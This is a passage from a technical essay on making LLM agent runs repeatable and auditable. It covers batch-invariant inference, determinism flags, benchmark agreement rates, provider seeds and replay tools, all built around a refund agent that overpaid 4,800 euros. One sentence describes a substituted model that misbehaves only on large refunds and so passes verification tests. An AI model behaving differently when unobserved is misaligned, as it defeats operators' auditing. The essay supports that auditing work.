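A change of 0.02 in the score moves a probability of 50% by 0.5 percentage points, and a probability of 99% by only 0.02 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive it was to rounding, which could help the shop's investigator. If "480" had a probability of 99.9% when the shop reran the request, rounding is very unlikely to explain the 4,800, but at 50% rounding is a plausible explanation. The suggestion still needs testing, and it only works if the provider returns the probabilities.

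The two precision studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they compared different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests on a single processor and found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues changed the number of processors and found more variation in smaller batches. Neither result is a good reason to prefer a particular batch size.

### Changes to the served model

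A fixed snapshot keeps the model the same, but the provider can still change the hardware and software that run it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that after such a change, even a calculation that repeats exactly on a given setup may give a different result.

A customer usually can't see such a change. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a partial remedy. Developers could set a seed, and each reply included a code called `system_fingerprint` to help them notice changes in the system behind it. Even then, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results.

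One different answer on Tuesday doesn't mean the agent has changed, since the server may just have been busier than on Monday. To find out, the shop would have to compare many replies from before and after the suspected change.

### Tools, clocks, retries and parallel calls

An agent's input to the model often changes between runs too, because it includes what the tools returned. When the clerk first asked for the refund, the order database listed order 1001 as paid. If the shop repeats the request the next day, the database lists the order as refunded, and a good agent should behave differently. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a database row fixed or prevent a timeout.

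The date can also change the result, even without a tool call, because many programs include it in the model's instructions. If customers have 30 days to return an item, an agent could accept a request at 23:59 on the last day and refuse the same request two minutes later.

Whether an agent retries a request can depend on small differences in how fast a service responds. Suppose the agent's program waits up to 10 seconds for the payment service to confirm a refund. On Monday the service answers in 9 seconds and the refund is complete. On Tuesday it takes 11, so the program reports an error, and the model may try again, choose another way to pay, or ask a person for help. If the first attempt on Tuesday went through, trying again could pay the customer twice.

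Parallel calls are a cause that is easier to overlook. An agent may look up a customer's purchase and history at the same time to save a second or two. If its program adds the results to the conversation as they arrive, their order can change between runs, which gives the model a different input even when the facts are the same.

These causes are outside the model, so the developer can do more about them. The program can sort parallel results before passing them on, log every retry, and take the time from a recorded value instead of reading the clock in several places. In tests, it can use a frozen copy of the database or stored responses from an earlier run. Live systems can still change between runs, but these measures let an investigator tell whether the model received the same input twice.

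### How small differences compound

An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so a high rate of agreement at each step can still leave a low rate for the whole run. If each of 50 steps repeats 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole run repeats with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 61%. For the whole run to repeat 99% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.98% of the time.

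The steps of a run may not be independent, because a busy server can affect all of them. When each step of a 50-step run repeats 99% of the time, the share of runs that repeat completely can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if all the disagreements fall in the same 1% of runs, and 50% if no two fall in the same run. An operator who wants the real figure has to measure whole runs.

The same calculation applies to the tokens within a reply. If each token repeats 99.99% of the time, again independently, a 500-token reply repeats about 95% of the time, and a series of 50 such replies repeats only about 8% of the time. Many of these differences affect only the wording, not the agent's actions.

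### Making the model's output repeat

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make every routine batch-invariant, so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The software can then no longer split a row differently when few requests are waiting. Long conversations need extra care because a server may process them in pieces. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so the software always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

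Batch-invariant processing is slower. In the lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in its ordinary mode. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one, which is still 62% longer than in ordinary mode. SGLang's developers reduced the extra time to 34% on average with two of the three attention routines they tested (attention is the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones). With the third, it was 45% to 55%. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

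Gond and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode in January 2026, with all requests available at the start. It produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. This is consistent with LMSYS's average of 34% more time, which means about 26% fewer tokens per second.

The delays were much worse when requests arrived continuously. At 18 requests per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds instead of 2.84. The mode also slows down customers who don't need it. In a test where only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

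Gond's group built LLM-42 to avoid this. It relies on two observations. Most tokens come out the same whatever the batch, and most routines add in the same order if the amount of work is always the same size. LLM-42 therefore lets the server work in its usual way and checks the result afterwards:

1. Decode. The server generates a run of candidate tokens, such as 32, in ordinary changing batches. It doesn't release them yet.
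2. Verify. It runs those tokens through the same model again in one pass. This pass always has the same size, with dummy tokens as padding if necessary, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. Release. If the candidates match the tokens from the checking pass, the customer receives them.
4. Roll back. If they don't match, the server keeps everything before the first difference, takes the next token from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.

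The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small rounding differences could remain after a successful check and change a later token.

Checking tokens is much faster than generating them, because the model can process 32 known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. Longer runs are more efficient to check but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, the server recomputed about 7% of tokens with runs of 32 and 46% with runs of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs from several requests together.

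In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than in the ordinary mode. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. These speeds come from one small model, so they may not apply to a large one spread over many processors.

The LLM-42 prototype can't reuse the stored intermediate results from one turn of a conversation in the next. This limitation matters a lot for agents because they resend the earlier conversation at every step, so the server would have to process all of it again each time. Over a 50-step run, this could easily add more overhead than the checking. Checking also briefly pauses every other request on the server.

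LLM-42 adds a setting called `is_deterministic` to each request, which lets the developer ask for repeatable output. If a log copied this setting as its determinism flag, the investigator would know what the developer asked for but would still need evidence that the server delivered it. The shop also can't install LLM-42 or batch-invariant routines on another company's servers, so with a hosted model it depends on the provider to offer a repeatable mode.

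### The objection to forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues think it is a mistake to make repeatable output the normal goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and one fixed reply hides the others. Suppose the refund agent's model has a 99% chance of writing 480 and a 1% chance of writing 4,800. At temperature 0, with batch-invariant arithmetic, every test gives 480. The shop might conclude that the agent is safe, then run it at temperature 1 and overpay one customer in a hundred.

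They make the same argument about harmful replies. If one sampled reply is harmful with probability $q$, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $k$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

For $q$ = 1% and $k$ = 16, this is about 15%. A test that uses only the most likely reply may give a risk of zero.

The arithmetic is sound, but some of the experiments are less convincing. In one, models handled reworded questions better with sampling than at temperature 0. Claude, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79% to 82% at temperature 0. But the sampled result was a majority vote among ten replies, while the temperature 0 result was a single reply, so part of the gain may come from voting.

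Another experiment counts a reasoning problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, and compares that with one attempt at temperature 0. The larger number of attempts gives the first method an advantage. The caption of the summary table also describes its values as "simulated", so they are better read as an illustration than as measurements.

The larger problem is that the argument treats always taking the top token and making the arithmetic repeatable as the same choice. Only the first hides the model's other replies. SGLang's seeded sampling works at any temperature, so an auditor can run the refund request with seeds 1 to 1,000 at temperature 1 and count how often the model writes 4,800. If it does so with seed 617, the auditor can run that seed again, get the same reply, and then change one part of the input at a time to find the cause.

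Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work). They object to making such modes the norm for deployment and evaluation, and for evaluation the objection seems right. A shop that tests its agent at temperature 0 and runs it at temperature 1 hasn't tested the configuration it uses. But unrepeatable arithmetic doesn't help an auditor. If the provider accepts no seed, the shop can still take many samples to estimate how often the agent overpays, but when one of them comes out as 4,800, it has no sure way to reproduce that reply.

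## What a determinism flag should say and how to measure it

Some agents already write a determinism flag into their logs. In the open-source agent project described in Bijux's *Determinism (design notes)*, the program records a `replay_status` at the top of each run's log, which is `REPLAYABLE` if the model's temperature was 0.0 and `NON_REPLAYABLE` otherwise. If the refund agent followed this rule and logged `REPLAYABLE` for the 4,800-euro refund, an investigator would probably expect the same request to produce 4,800 again.

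That expectation could easily be wrong, because hosted models can give different replies at temperature 0 due to rounding and the other requests on the server. Conversely, a model on the shop's own server can repeat exactly at temperature 1 with a fixed seed, but the log would still show `NON_REPLAYABLE`. The rule also ignores tools, so a run that read the live order database gets the same status as one that read a frozen copy. Some of the newest models don't accept a temperature, so all their runs would be `NON_REPLAYABLE`, which is cautious but doesn't help anyone tell a stable step from an unstable one.

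Bijux's design notes call a program deterministic if it goes through its phases in a fixed order and records its settings, and they say explicitly that this doesn't guarantee identical text. Bijux's *Determinism invariants (spec)* is a little more careful. It requires `NON_REPLAYABLE` above temperature 0 but only recommends `REPLAYABLE` at 0, so a programmer with a good reason can withhold it. Someone who has only the log can't see this definition or these rules.

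The word "replayable" is part of the problem. Paxman, another open-source tool, calls a run replayable if the program can rebuild it from recorded outputs without calling the model again, and reproducible if a fresh run gives exactly the same bytes. A run at temperature 1 is therefore replayable if the program stored the replies, even though a fresh run may produce different ones. A determinism flag should state whether a fresh run would give the same output, because that is what an investigator will assume it means.

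### Six fields instead of one

A more useful flag has six fields. The example is for the step in which the refund agent's model chooses the amount.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model call, one tool call or a whole run | The model call that requests the payment |
| Value | Expected to repeat, not expected to repeat, or unknown | Expected to repeat |
| Basis | Declared, measured or enforced, with the evidence | Measured: 300 further runs, no differences |
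| Conditions | Everything the operator held fixed, and what it could not fix | Fixed model snapshot, same input, temperature not sent, no seed |
| Comparison | Which parts of the results had to match | Tool name, order number and amount, but not the wording of the note |
| Date | When the operator made the measurement or declaration | 9–15 November 2026 |

Stating the flag's scope keeps readers from applying a narrow result to a whole run. Bijux's *Determinism Guarantees*, written for a related tool, does this well by listing each component separately. The tool's keyword search is deterministic if the document collection stays the same, because the program rounds scores and breaks ties by document number. Calls to outside tools and language models are deterministic only if the program replays frozen outputs. An investigator can use such a list to see which steps to suspect.

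The flag must allow "unknown" as well as yes and no. Most operators have never rerun most of their agent's steps, and they will guess if yes and no are the only choices. A missing entry is not the same as "unknown", since it may only mean that an older version of the program wrote the log.

The conditions should come from the request the program actually sent, and a setting left out of that request should be recorded as "not sent" rather than as zero. The date matters because a provider can change its servers without changing the model's name, so a measurement from June is weak evidence about a refund in November.

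### Declared, measured and enforced flags

A declared flag relies on the person who sets it being right, and databases have used such flags for decades. A programmer who adds a function to PostgreSQL can label it `IMMUTABLE` (the same arguments always give the same result), `STABLE` (the same arguments give the same result within one query, but may not in the next) or `VOLATILE` (the result can change at any time). PostgreSQL uses the label to avoid repeated work, for instance by computing an `IMMUTABLE` function once and keeping the result. MySQL has only two labels, `DETERMINISTIC` and `NOT DETERMINISTIC`.

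Neither database checks that these labels are true. If a programmer labels a currency conversion `IMMUTABLE` although it reads the exchange rate from a table, PostgreSQL may keep using an old rate. In MySQL, a function wrongly labeled `DETERMINISTIC` can make a copy of the database differ from the original if the copy is updated by rerunning the same commands. Unlabeled functions rightly default to `VOLATILE` in PostgreSQL and `NOT DETERMINISTIC` in MySQL. `STABLE` is also a good model for many agent tools, such as an order lookup that returns the same result until someone changes the order.

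The Model Context Protocol has similar flags for tools. In its 2025 versions, a developer can attach hints that a tool only reads data, may destroy data, is idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect), or interacts with an open-ended outside world such as the web. None of these hints concerns determinism. The specification also warns against relying on hints from untrusted servers, which is sensible because the developer of a harmful tool also writes its hints.

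For a measured flag, the operator runs the step repeatedly and reports how often the results agreed. For an enforced flag, a mechanism such as batch-invariant routines or the checking pass in LLM-42 makes the output repeat. Zhou cites EigenAI, a system whose output is bit-for-bit identical across runs on the same type of graphics processor. That restriction belongs in the conditions field, along with evidence that the mechanism was switched on for the step.

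Enforcement is usually the strongest basis for a determinism flag and declaration the weakest, but a declaration is enough for some steps. For example, anyone can read the few lines of code that convert euros into cents and see that the same input will give the same output. A declaration about a language model is very weak evidence, because nobody can check it by reading the model.

### Repeated decisions, different actions

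The comparison field can change the result completely. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study from IBM, showed this with 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In compliance triage, the agent looks into a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. In data operations, it looks into a faulty record and decides whether to repair, escalate or quarantine it. Each task had 50 cases. Local models ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran it three times.

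The percentages below are the share of cases in which all the runs agreed.

| Task and model | Cases | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance triage** | | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (local) | 50 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 50 | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
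| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 3 | 68% | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 3 | 72% | 98% | 44% |
| Granite 3.3 (local, used no tools) | 50 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Data operations** | | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (local) | 50 | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 50 | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
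| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

In data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only the first called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. An operator who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

Conversely, on three compliance cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. A flag based only on tool use would have missed the difference.

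The refund agent could call the right tools in the right order and still pay the wrong amount. Paying 480 euros and paying 4,800 euros each take one call to the payment tool and differ only in an argument. This study could not compare arguments because its logs didn't consistently keep them.

The most instructive detail for flag designers is that the program logged a temperature of 0 for the Claude runs but left the temperature out of its requests to Anthropic, so those runs used the provider's default. Under Bijux's rule, all of them would have been `REPLAYABLE`, including those from the configuration that repeated its tool sequence on 26% of cases.

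The program also recorded a decision when it could not find a valid one in the model's reply. It used the last option on the list, which was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations. Three unreadable replies would therefore count as three matching decisions, and the logs don't show how often this happened.

The models are harder to compare because they were run different numbers of times. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Khatchadourian calculates that three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43% of the time. The hosted models had the easier test because they were run fewer times, but they still repeated their tool sequences less often than the local models that used tools. The cause is unclear because the models, settings and software all differed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages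 are a poor guide to current agents.

### The same tasks with newer models

Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) repeated the two tasks on 23 July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests deliberately left out all sampling settings. Each model ran all 100 cases three times, and this time the logs included the arguments and results of the tool calls. Excluding cases with an incomplete record left 570 of the 600 runs.

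| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures use a different scale from the earlier ones, so the two sets can't be compared directly, even though these look better. For each case, *DFAH-Bench* takes the share of runs that gave the most common result, then averages those shares across cases. If two of three runs agree, the case scores 67%, where the earlier study would have counted it as a failure. *DFAH-Bench* also rescored older records, apparently including the same Claude Sonnet 4 runs on data operations. On the new scale, their 84% for decisions becomes 94.7%, and their 26% for tool sequences becomes 67.3%.

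The lowest possible score for three runs is 33%, when all three differ. If $u$ is the share of cases in which all three runs were identical, the average score is at least

$$u + \frac{1-u}{3}$$

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45.0% for complete tool calls, so $u$ was at most about 18%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, $u$ was at most about 27%. A flag that gives a rate has to include how the operator calculated it, because the same runs can look fairly stable or very unstable depending on the method.

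The newer Claude was no more repeatable than the older one, Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 94.3% for decisions and 73.3% for tool names across both tasks on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the software around the models changed between the two tests.

Exact comparison of arguments can also be too strict. In three runs of one data-operations case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. It worded its reason to the human team differently each time, which hardly matters. But it also used different terms to search the history of earlier fixes. One search found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases, so the model had different evidence, which could matter. For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise is to compare the order number, recipient and amount exactly and leave out free text.

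Some set-ups do give repeatable results. Two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, each ran another 50 cases eight times, using a fixed routine of four tools. Of the 100 model-case pairs, 99 had valid records, and in all 99 the decisions, final text and complete tool calls were identical across runs. The fixed routine probably helped, because it left the models few choices.

High agreement can also come from incomplete logs. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, then all the calls, from the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly. Agreement stayed perfect because every record had lost the same thing. Checking the records against a list of required tools caught only half of the deletions, since the tools were optional in the other runs. Comparing each record with a second record made when the tools finished caught all of them. An operator should check that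 the logs are complete before calculating any rate.

Averages can hide changes too. An older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 99.625% for both decisions and tool names, but the two did not always change together. One case had a changed tool sequence with the same decision, and another had a changed decision with the same sequence. The operator should keep the result for each case as well as the average.

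### Repeatable, idempotent, correct and safe

A deterministic step is not necessarily safe to run twice. Suppose a payment tool always replies "paid 480 euros" to a request for 480 euros. Its reply is deterministic, but if the agent sends the request twice, the customer receives 960 euros. If the request carries a unique key and the tool ignores duplicates, a repeated request pays nothing more, so the payment is idempotent. The second reply may then change to "already paid", so a tool can be idempotent even though its replies differ. A program that decides whether to retry a payment needs to know whether the payment is idempotent, and it can't learn that from a determinism flag.

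Repeating an answer does not make it correct, either. In one of the *DFAH-Bench* tests, the model Granite 4.1 had to compare two sets of accounts and escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. It found a difference of 2,000 cents, which it should have escalated, but it chose "investigate" in all three runs.

A larger test in the same work found that the more repeatable of two systems was also the less accurate. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations in which a banking agent proposes an action, such as changing a customer's email address. The rules permitted the action in a third of them and forbade it in another third, and some evidence was missing in the rest. Two automated checkers had to allow the action, block it or send it for review. One was a language model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, that wrote out its decision. The other was Jev, a service that picks a category and returns a probability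 for each option.

| | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across three requests | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong decision every time | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed an action with evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

If a company chose its checker by repeatability, it would choose the one that got nearly half of the decisions wrong. (Some of the agreement may also come from stored replies, since the study could not rule out that the providers had cached the answers.)

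Safety is also a separate property. A tool that returns a customer's full record, including the home address, to anyone who enters an order number is unsafe, even if it gives the same accurate answer every time and calling it twice changes nothing. An agent's output can also vary harmlessly, as when it words its apologies differently each time.

### Nine models at temperature 0

Zhou compared the repeatability of nine models from seven providers, using temperature 0 and 100 prompts of six types. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to the companies that run the models. Zhou measured how similar two replies were by comparing them character by character:

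$$\text{CharMatch} = \frac{\text{positions with the same character in both replies}}{\text{length of the longer reply}}$$

| Model | Average CharMatch between replies to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

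A log would show "temperature 0" for both the first model and the last, which is probably the best evidence against using the setting as a flag. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and a small early difference can grow over that chain. But DeepSeek V3 scored lower than two of them and wasn't listed as a reasoning model. Several companies also host the open models, so some of the variation may come from OpenRouter sending requests to different hosts.

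The numbers need some caution because nine models, 100 prompts and 10 repetitions would make 9,000 requests, but Zhou reports 5,400. The variation within each model was also large. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.617 with a standard deviation of 0.363, so many of its replies matched almost completely and many hardly matched at all.

CharMatch is also a poor measure for an agent that handles money. "Refund 480 euros" and "Refunded 480 euros" differ only in tense but score 33%, because the two extra letters shift everything after them. "Refund 480 euros" and "Refund 980 euros" score 94%, even though the second refund is 500 euros larger.

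For the "statistical" level in Zhou's certificates, the CharMatch threshold is 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. Replies from different models average 0.114 in the study, so an agent could swap its model for a completely different one and still pass a typical check at the prose threshold. This contradicts Zhou's reason for considering 0.10 safe, which is that replies from different models score lower. A separate analysis in the paper puts the best threshold for telling models apart at 0.146, which would be a better choice but would still produce errors.

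More broadly, Zhou proposes that providers publish how repeatable their models are, much as makers of encryption hardware state a security level. This would be useful, but it would be another declared flag unless the provider also published the test.

### How much a series of matches proves

Suppose the shop sends the same refund request another $n$ times and every result matches the first. Let $d$ be the chance that a further run differs from the first. If the runs are independent and the conditions stay fixed, the chance that all $n$ match is $(1-d)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $d$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

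$$(1-d)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Further runs, all matching | 95% upper bound on the rate of difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the true rate were above the bound, an unbroken series of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

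Eight matches are weak evidence, because an agent that pays a different amount one time in a hundred would still match eight times in a row about 92% of the time. The IBM study provides even weaker evidence on any single case, because it compares the other runs with the first. Its eight runs provide seven comparisons, and its three runs provide only two, which is consistent with a difference rate of up to 78%.

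If a run differs, the operator should report it and not restart the count. One difference in 300 further runs raises the upper bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%, which may still be good enough.

Independence between runs is the assumption most likely to fail. Requests sent in the same second may end up in the same batch, and a provider may return a stored reply instead of running the model again. Three hundred matches on a quiet Sunday night may also be poor evidence of what happens on a busy Monday. The shop should spread the runs over different times of day, but not over months, because the provider may change its servers in the meantime and the results would then mix two different systems. A week seems a reasonable compromise. The shop also needs a test account with the payment company so that the 300 runs don't send real refunds.

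The bound applies only to the request that the shop repeated. For another request, "480" and "4,800" might be almost equally likely, so the results could vary much more. To learn about refund requests in general, the shop can pick 300 of them at random and run each one twice. If every pair matches, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance that two runs of a random refund request differ. This takes 600 runs, but it is the better test for a flag that the program will attach to new requests.

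Zhou uses the formula in this second way, with different prompts, to put an upper bound on how often a substituted model could behave differently from the declared one. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 9% if the outputs match on 50 prompts and 0.9% if they match on 500. The bound holds only if the test prompts are typical of real use. An attacker's model that misbehaves only on refunds above 5,000 euros would pass every test if no prompt mentioned such a refund.

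### Settings, seeds and fingerprints from providers

A customer of a hosted model can record only the conditions that the provider exposes. OpenAI made the most explicit attempt to help. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, November 2023), now archived, introduced a seed and a `system_fingerprint` for two models.

The Chat Completions interface still has both the seed and the fingerprint. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes the seed as a beta feature for which the system will "make a best effort to sample deterministically", without a guarantee. A reply may come without a fingerprint. Old measurements no longer apply once the fingerprint changes, but replies can differ even while it stays the same, because it doesn't record which other requests were in the batch.

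OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer complains that Responses has no seed and that Chat Completions marks it as deprecated, although OpenAI's reference page doesn't use that word. A seed still removes most of the variation at a normal temperature, even if the model's probabilities change slightly on every run. For example, if "480" has a probability of 99%, tiny changes in the probabilities will rarely alter a seeded draw. A reply in the thread is therefore too harsh in calling the seed "quite pointless" if the probabilities change on every run.

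Temperature is also becoming harder to set. A user-compiled table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is set to "none". Another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request doesn't mention reasoning, while GPT-5.5 rejects it. OpenAI lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra, but not "none", so that model probably doesn't accept a temperature either.

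Other providers offer no more certainty. Microsoft's undated list of OpenAI models that support reproducible output on Azure includes none newer than the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. Anthropic is phasing out the temperature setting too, and its interface had no seed setting in 2025. Google's Gemini interface did accept a seed that year, also without a guarantee of reproducible output.

For many current models, the conditions field will contain "temperature not accepted, no seed, no fingerprint". The shop can't enforce repeatability on such a model and has no basis for declaring it. It can measure how often the model gives the same output for the same input, or enter "unknown".

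## Checking a record by replay and re-execution

The shop can check the record of its agent's 4,800-euro payment even if it can't predict whether the agent would pay that amount again. Engineers use "replay" for two different checks. Recorded replay reruns the agent's program with the stored answers from the model and the tools, so it tests the program. Re-execution calls the model again and compares the result with the record to test whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the stored output.

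| Question about the refund | Recorded replay | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| What did the program do with the reply it received? | Shows it exactly | Can't tell |
| Would a limit in the payment tool have stopped this refund? | Can answer | Not needed |
| Did the declared model write "4,800"? | Can't tell | Gives evidence, if the verifier has the model |
| How often would the model write "4,800"? | Can't tell | Only through many fresh runs |

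A stored reply proves at most what the program received. If the shop replays it a thousand times and gets 4,800 each time, the shop has still seen only one reply from the model.

### Recorded replay step by step

The details vary between tools, but a replay of the refund would go roughly as follows.

1. Capture every outside input. During the live run, the program saves the model's replies, the tools' results, and anything else that could change its behaviour, such as the time or a random number.
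2. Give each input a key. The key is usually a hash of the request that produced the input. In Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, a documentation page for a program that coordinates agents, the key covers the model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum length. Nakajima also includes the tool definitions and the required output format, and uses the tool's name and arguments as the key for a tool result.
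3. Feed the inputs back in order. The agent may look up order 1001 twice and get "paid" the first time and "refunded" the second. The key is the same, so the replay has to return the two answers in their original order.
4. Stop on a missing entry. If the program sends a request that isn't in the record, or sends one more often than before, Bernstein aborts the run. Developers can switch on a fallback to the live model, but the result is then no longer a pure replay.

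agentrr, another open-source tool, also has a strict mode that stops at the first divergence. This strictness can expose inputs that nobody thought to capture. A step that reads the computer's clock fails Nakajima's strict replay, which names the event responsible, but passes the more permissive mode.

Replay works however erratic the model is. Let $s_t$ be the state of the agent's program after step $t$, and $r_t$ the answer it receives from outside at that step:

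$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, r_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_n = F(s_0, r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

The answers can vary in a live run, but once they are fixed, the program is a deterministic function of its starting state and the recorded answers.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), which deals with debugging groups of agents, gives the conditions for replaying a run from its record. The task, code and settings must stay the same. The program must do the same thing whenever it has the same state and input, but the live model does not have to be deterministic. The record must contain everything from outside that affects the state, including decisions about which agent runs next. The replay must check both the position and the content of each request before it returns a stored answer.

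*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses a similar idea to prove properties of agents before they run. In the proofs, an imaginary "oracle" can supply any sequence of model responses, so a spending limit proved for every sequence holds whatever the model writes. But Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside signals faithfully, and replay has the same weakness. If the model wrote 4,800 but the record contains 480, the replay will be deterministic but will use the wrong number.

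### Recording at the network and in durable workflows

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that lets a developer capture an agent's inputs without changing the agent's code. It places a proxy between the agent and the network to record each request and response. During replay, the agent has no network access. For each step $s$, a matching function $K(s)$ computes a key, and the tool returns the response stored under that key.

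Mudasiru replayed five workloads a total of 250 times and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the maximum. The median step took 98.3% less time than in the live run. Both results are expected from a tool whose documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". They are evidence that the matching worked on those five workloads, but the replays did not test whether a model would repeat its answers.

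A network proxy also misses inputs that never cross the network, such as a clock reading or a random number generated inside the program. The roadmap for agrepl includes fuzzy or AI-based matching of requests. That might be useful for debugging, but it would be a poor basis for evidence, because the tool could answer a request with the response stored for a similar one.

Durable-execution systems such as Temporal also record outside calls, but they do it to let a program continue after a crash. The developer divides the program into workflow code, which must be repeatable, and activities, which make the outside calls. Temporal stores the result of each finished activity. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning, supplies the stored results, and resumes live calls at the first unfinished activity. A refund agent that crashes after the model has chosen an amount can therefore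 continue without having the model choose again.

If the machine crashes after making a payment but before storing the result, Temporal will normally retry the payment, so the payment tool needs to be idempotent.

### When changed code sends a new request

After an incident, the shop will want to test a fix. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to do this called cut-point replay, which takes some answers from the record and runs other parts of the agent live with new code. One of its six test incidents is a wrong refund, where the agent used the order number as the amount. The test feeds the recorded model reply to the repaired payment tool and checks that the tool now rejects it.

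In all six incidents, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Full replay, which takes every answer from the record, couldn't distinguish the two because the repaired tool never ran. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Cut-point tests caught 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while full replay caught none. The models in these experiments were simulations with fixed answers, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how well it works with a real provider.

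Replay can use the record only until the new code does something the old code didn't do in the original run. Suppose the shop adds a limit of 1,000 euros to the payment tool. Replay can show that the tool would have refused the 4,800-euro payment. The program then has to tell the model about the refusal, but the record has no reply to a refusal because the original payment succeeded. The shop can stop the replay there or call the live model, which gives one sample of what the agent might do next.

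Changing the agent's instructions is a bigger problem for replay, because even the first request to the model then has no recorded response. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on. Khatchadourian likewise requires an explicit rule for tool calls that don't match the record.

The replay tool that Chawla and Koul describe counts how often the program makes each kind of call and returns the stored answers by number. If the number of calls stays the same, a new prompt could therefore receive the old prompt's answer without any warning. The tool also relies on developers to mark the calls that need recording, and unmarked calls run live. For evidence, checking each call's content as well as its position is clearly better.

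### Telling rounding from a different model

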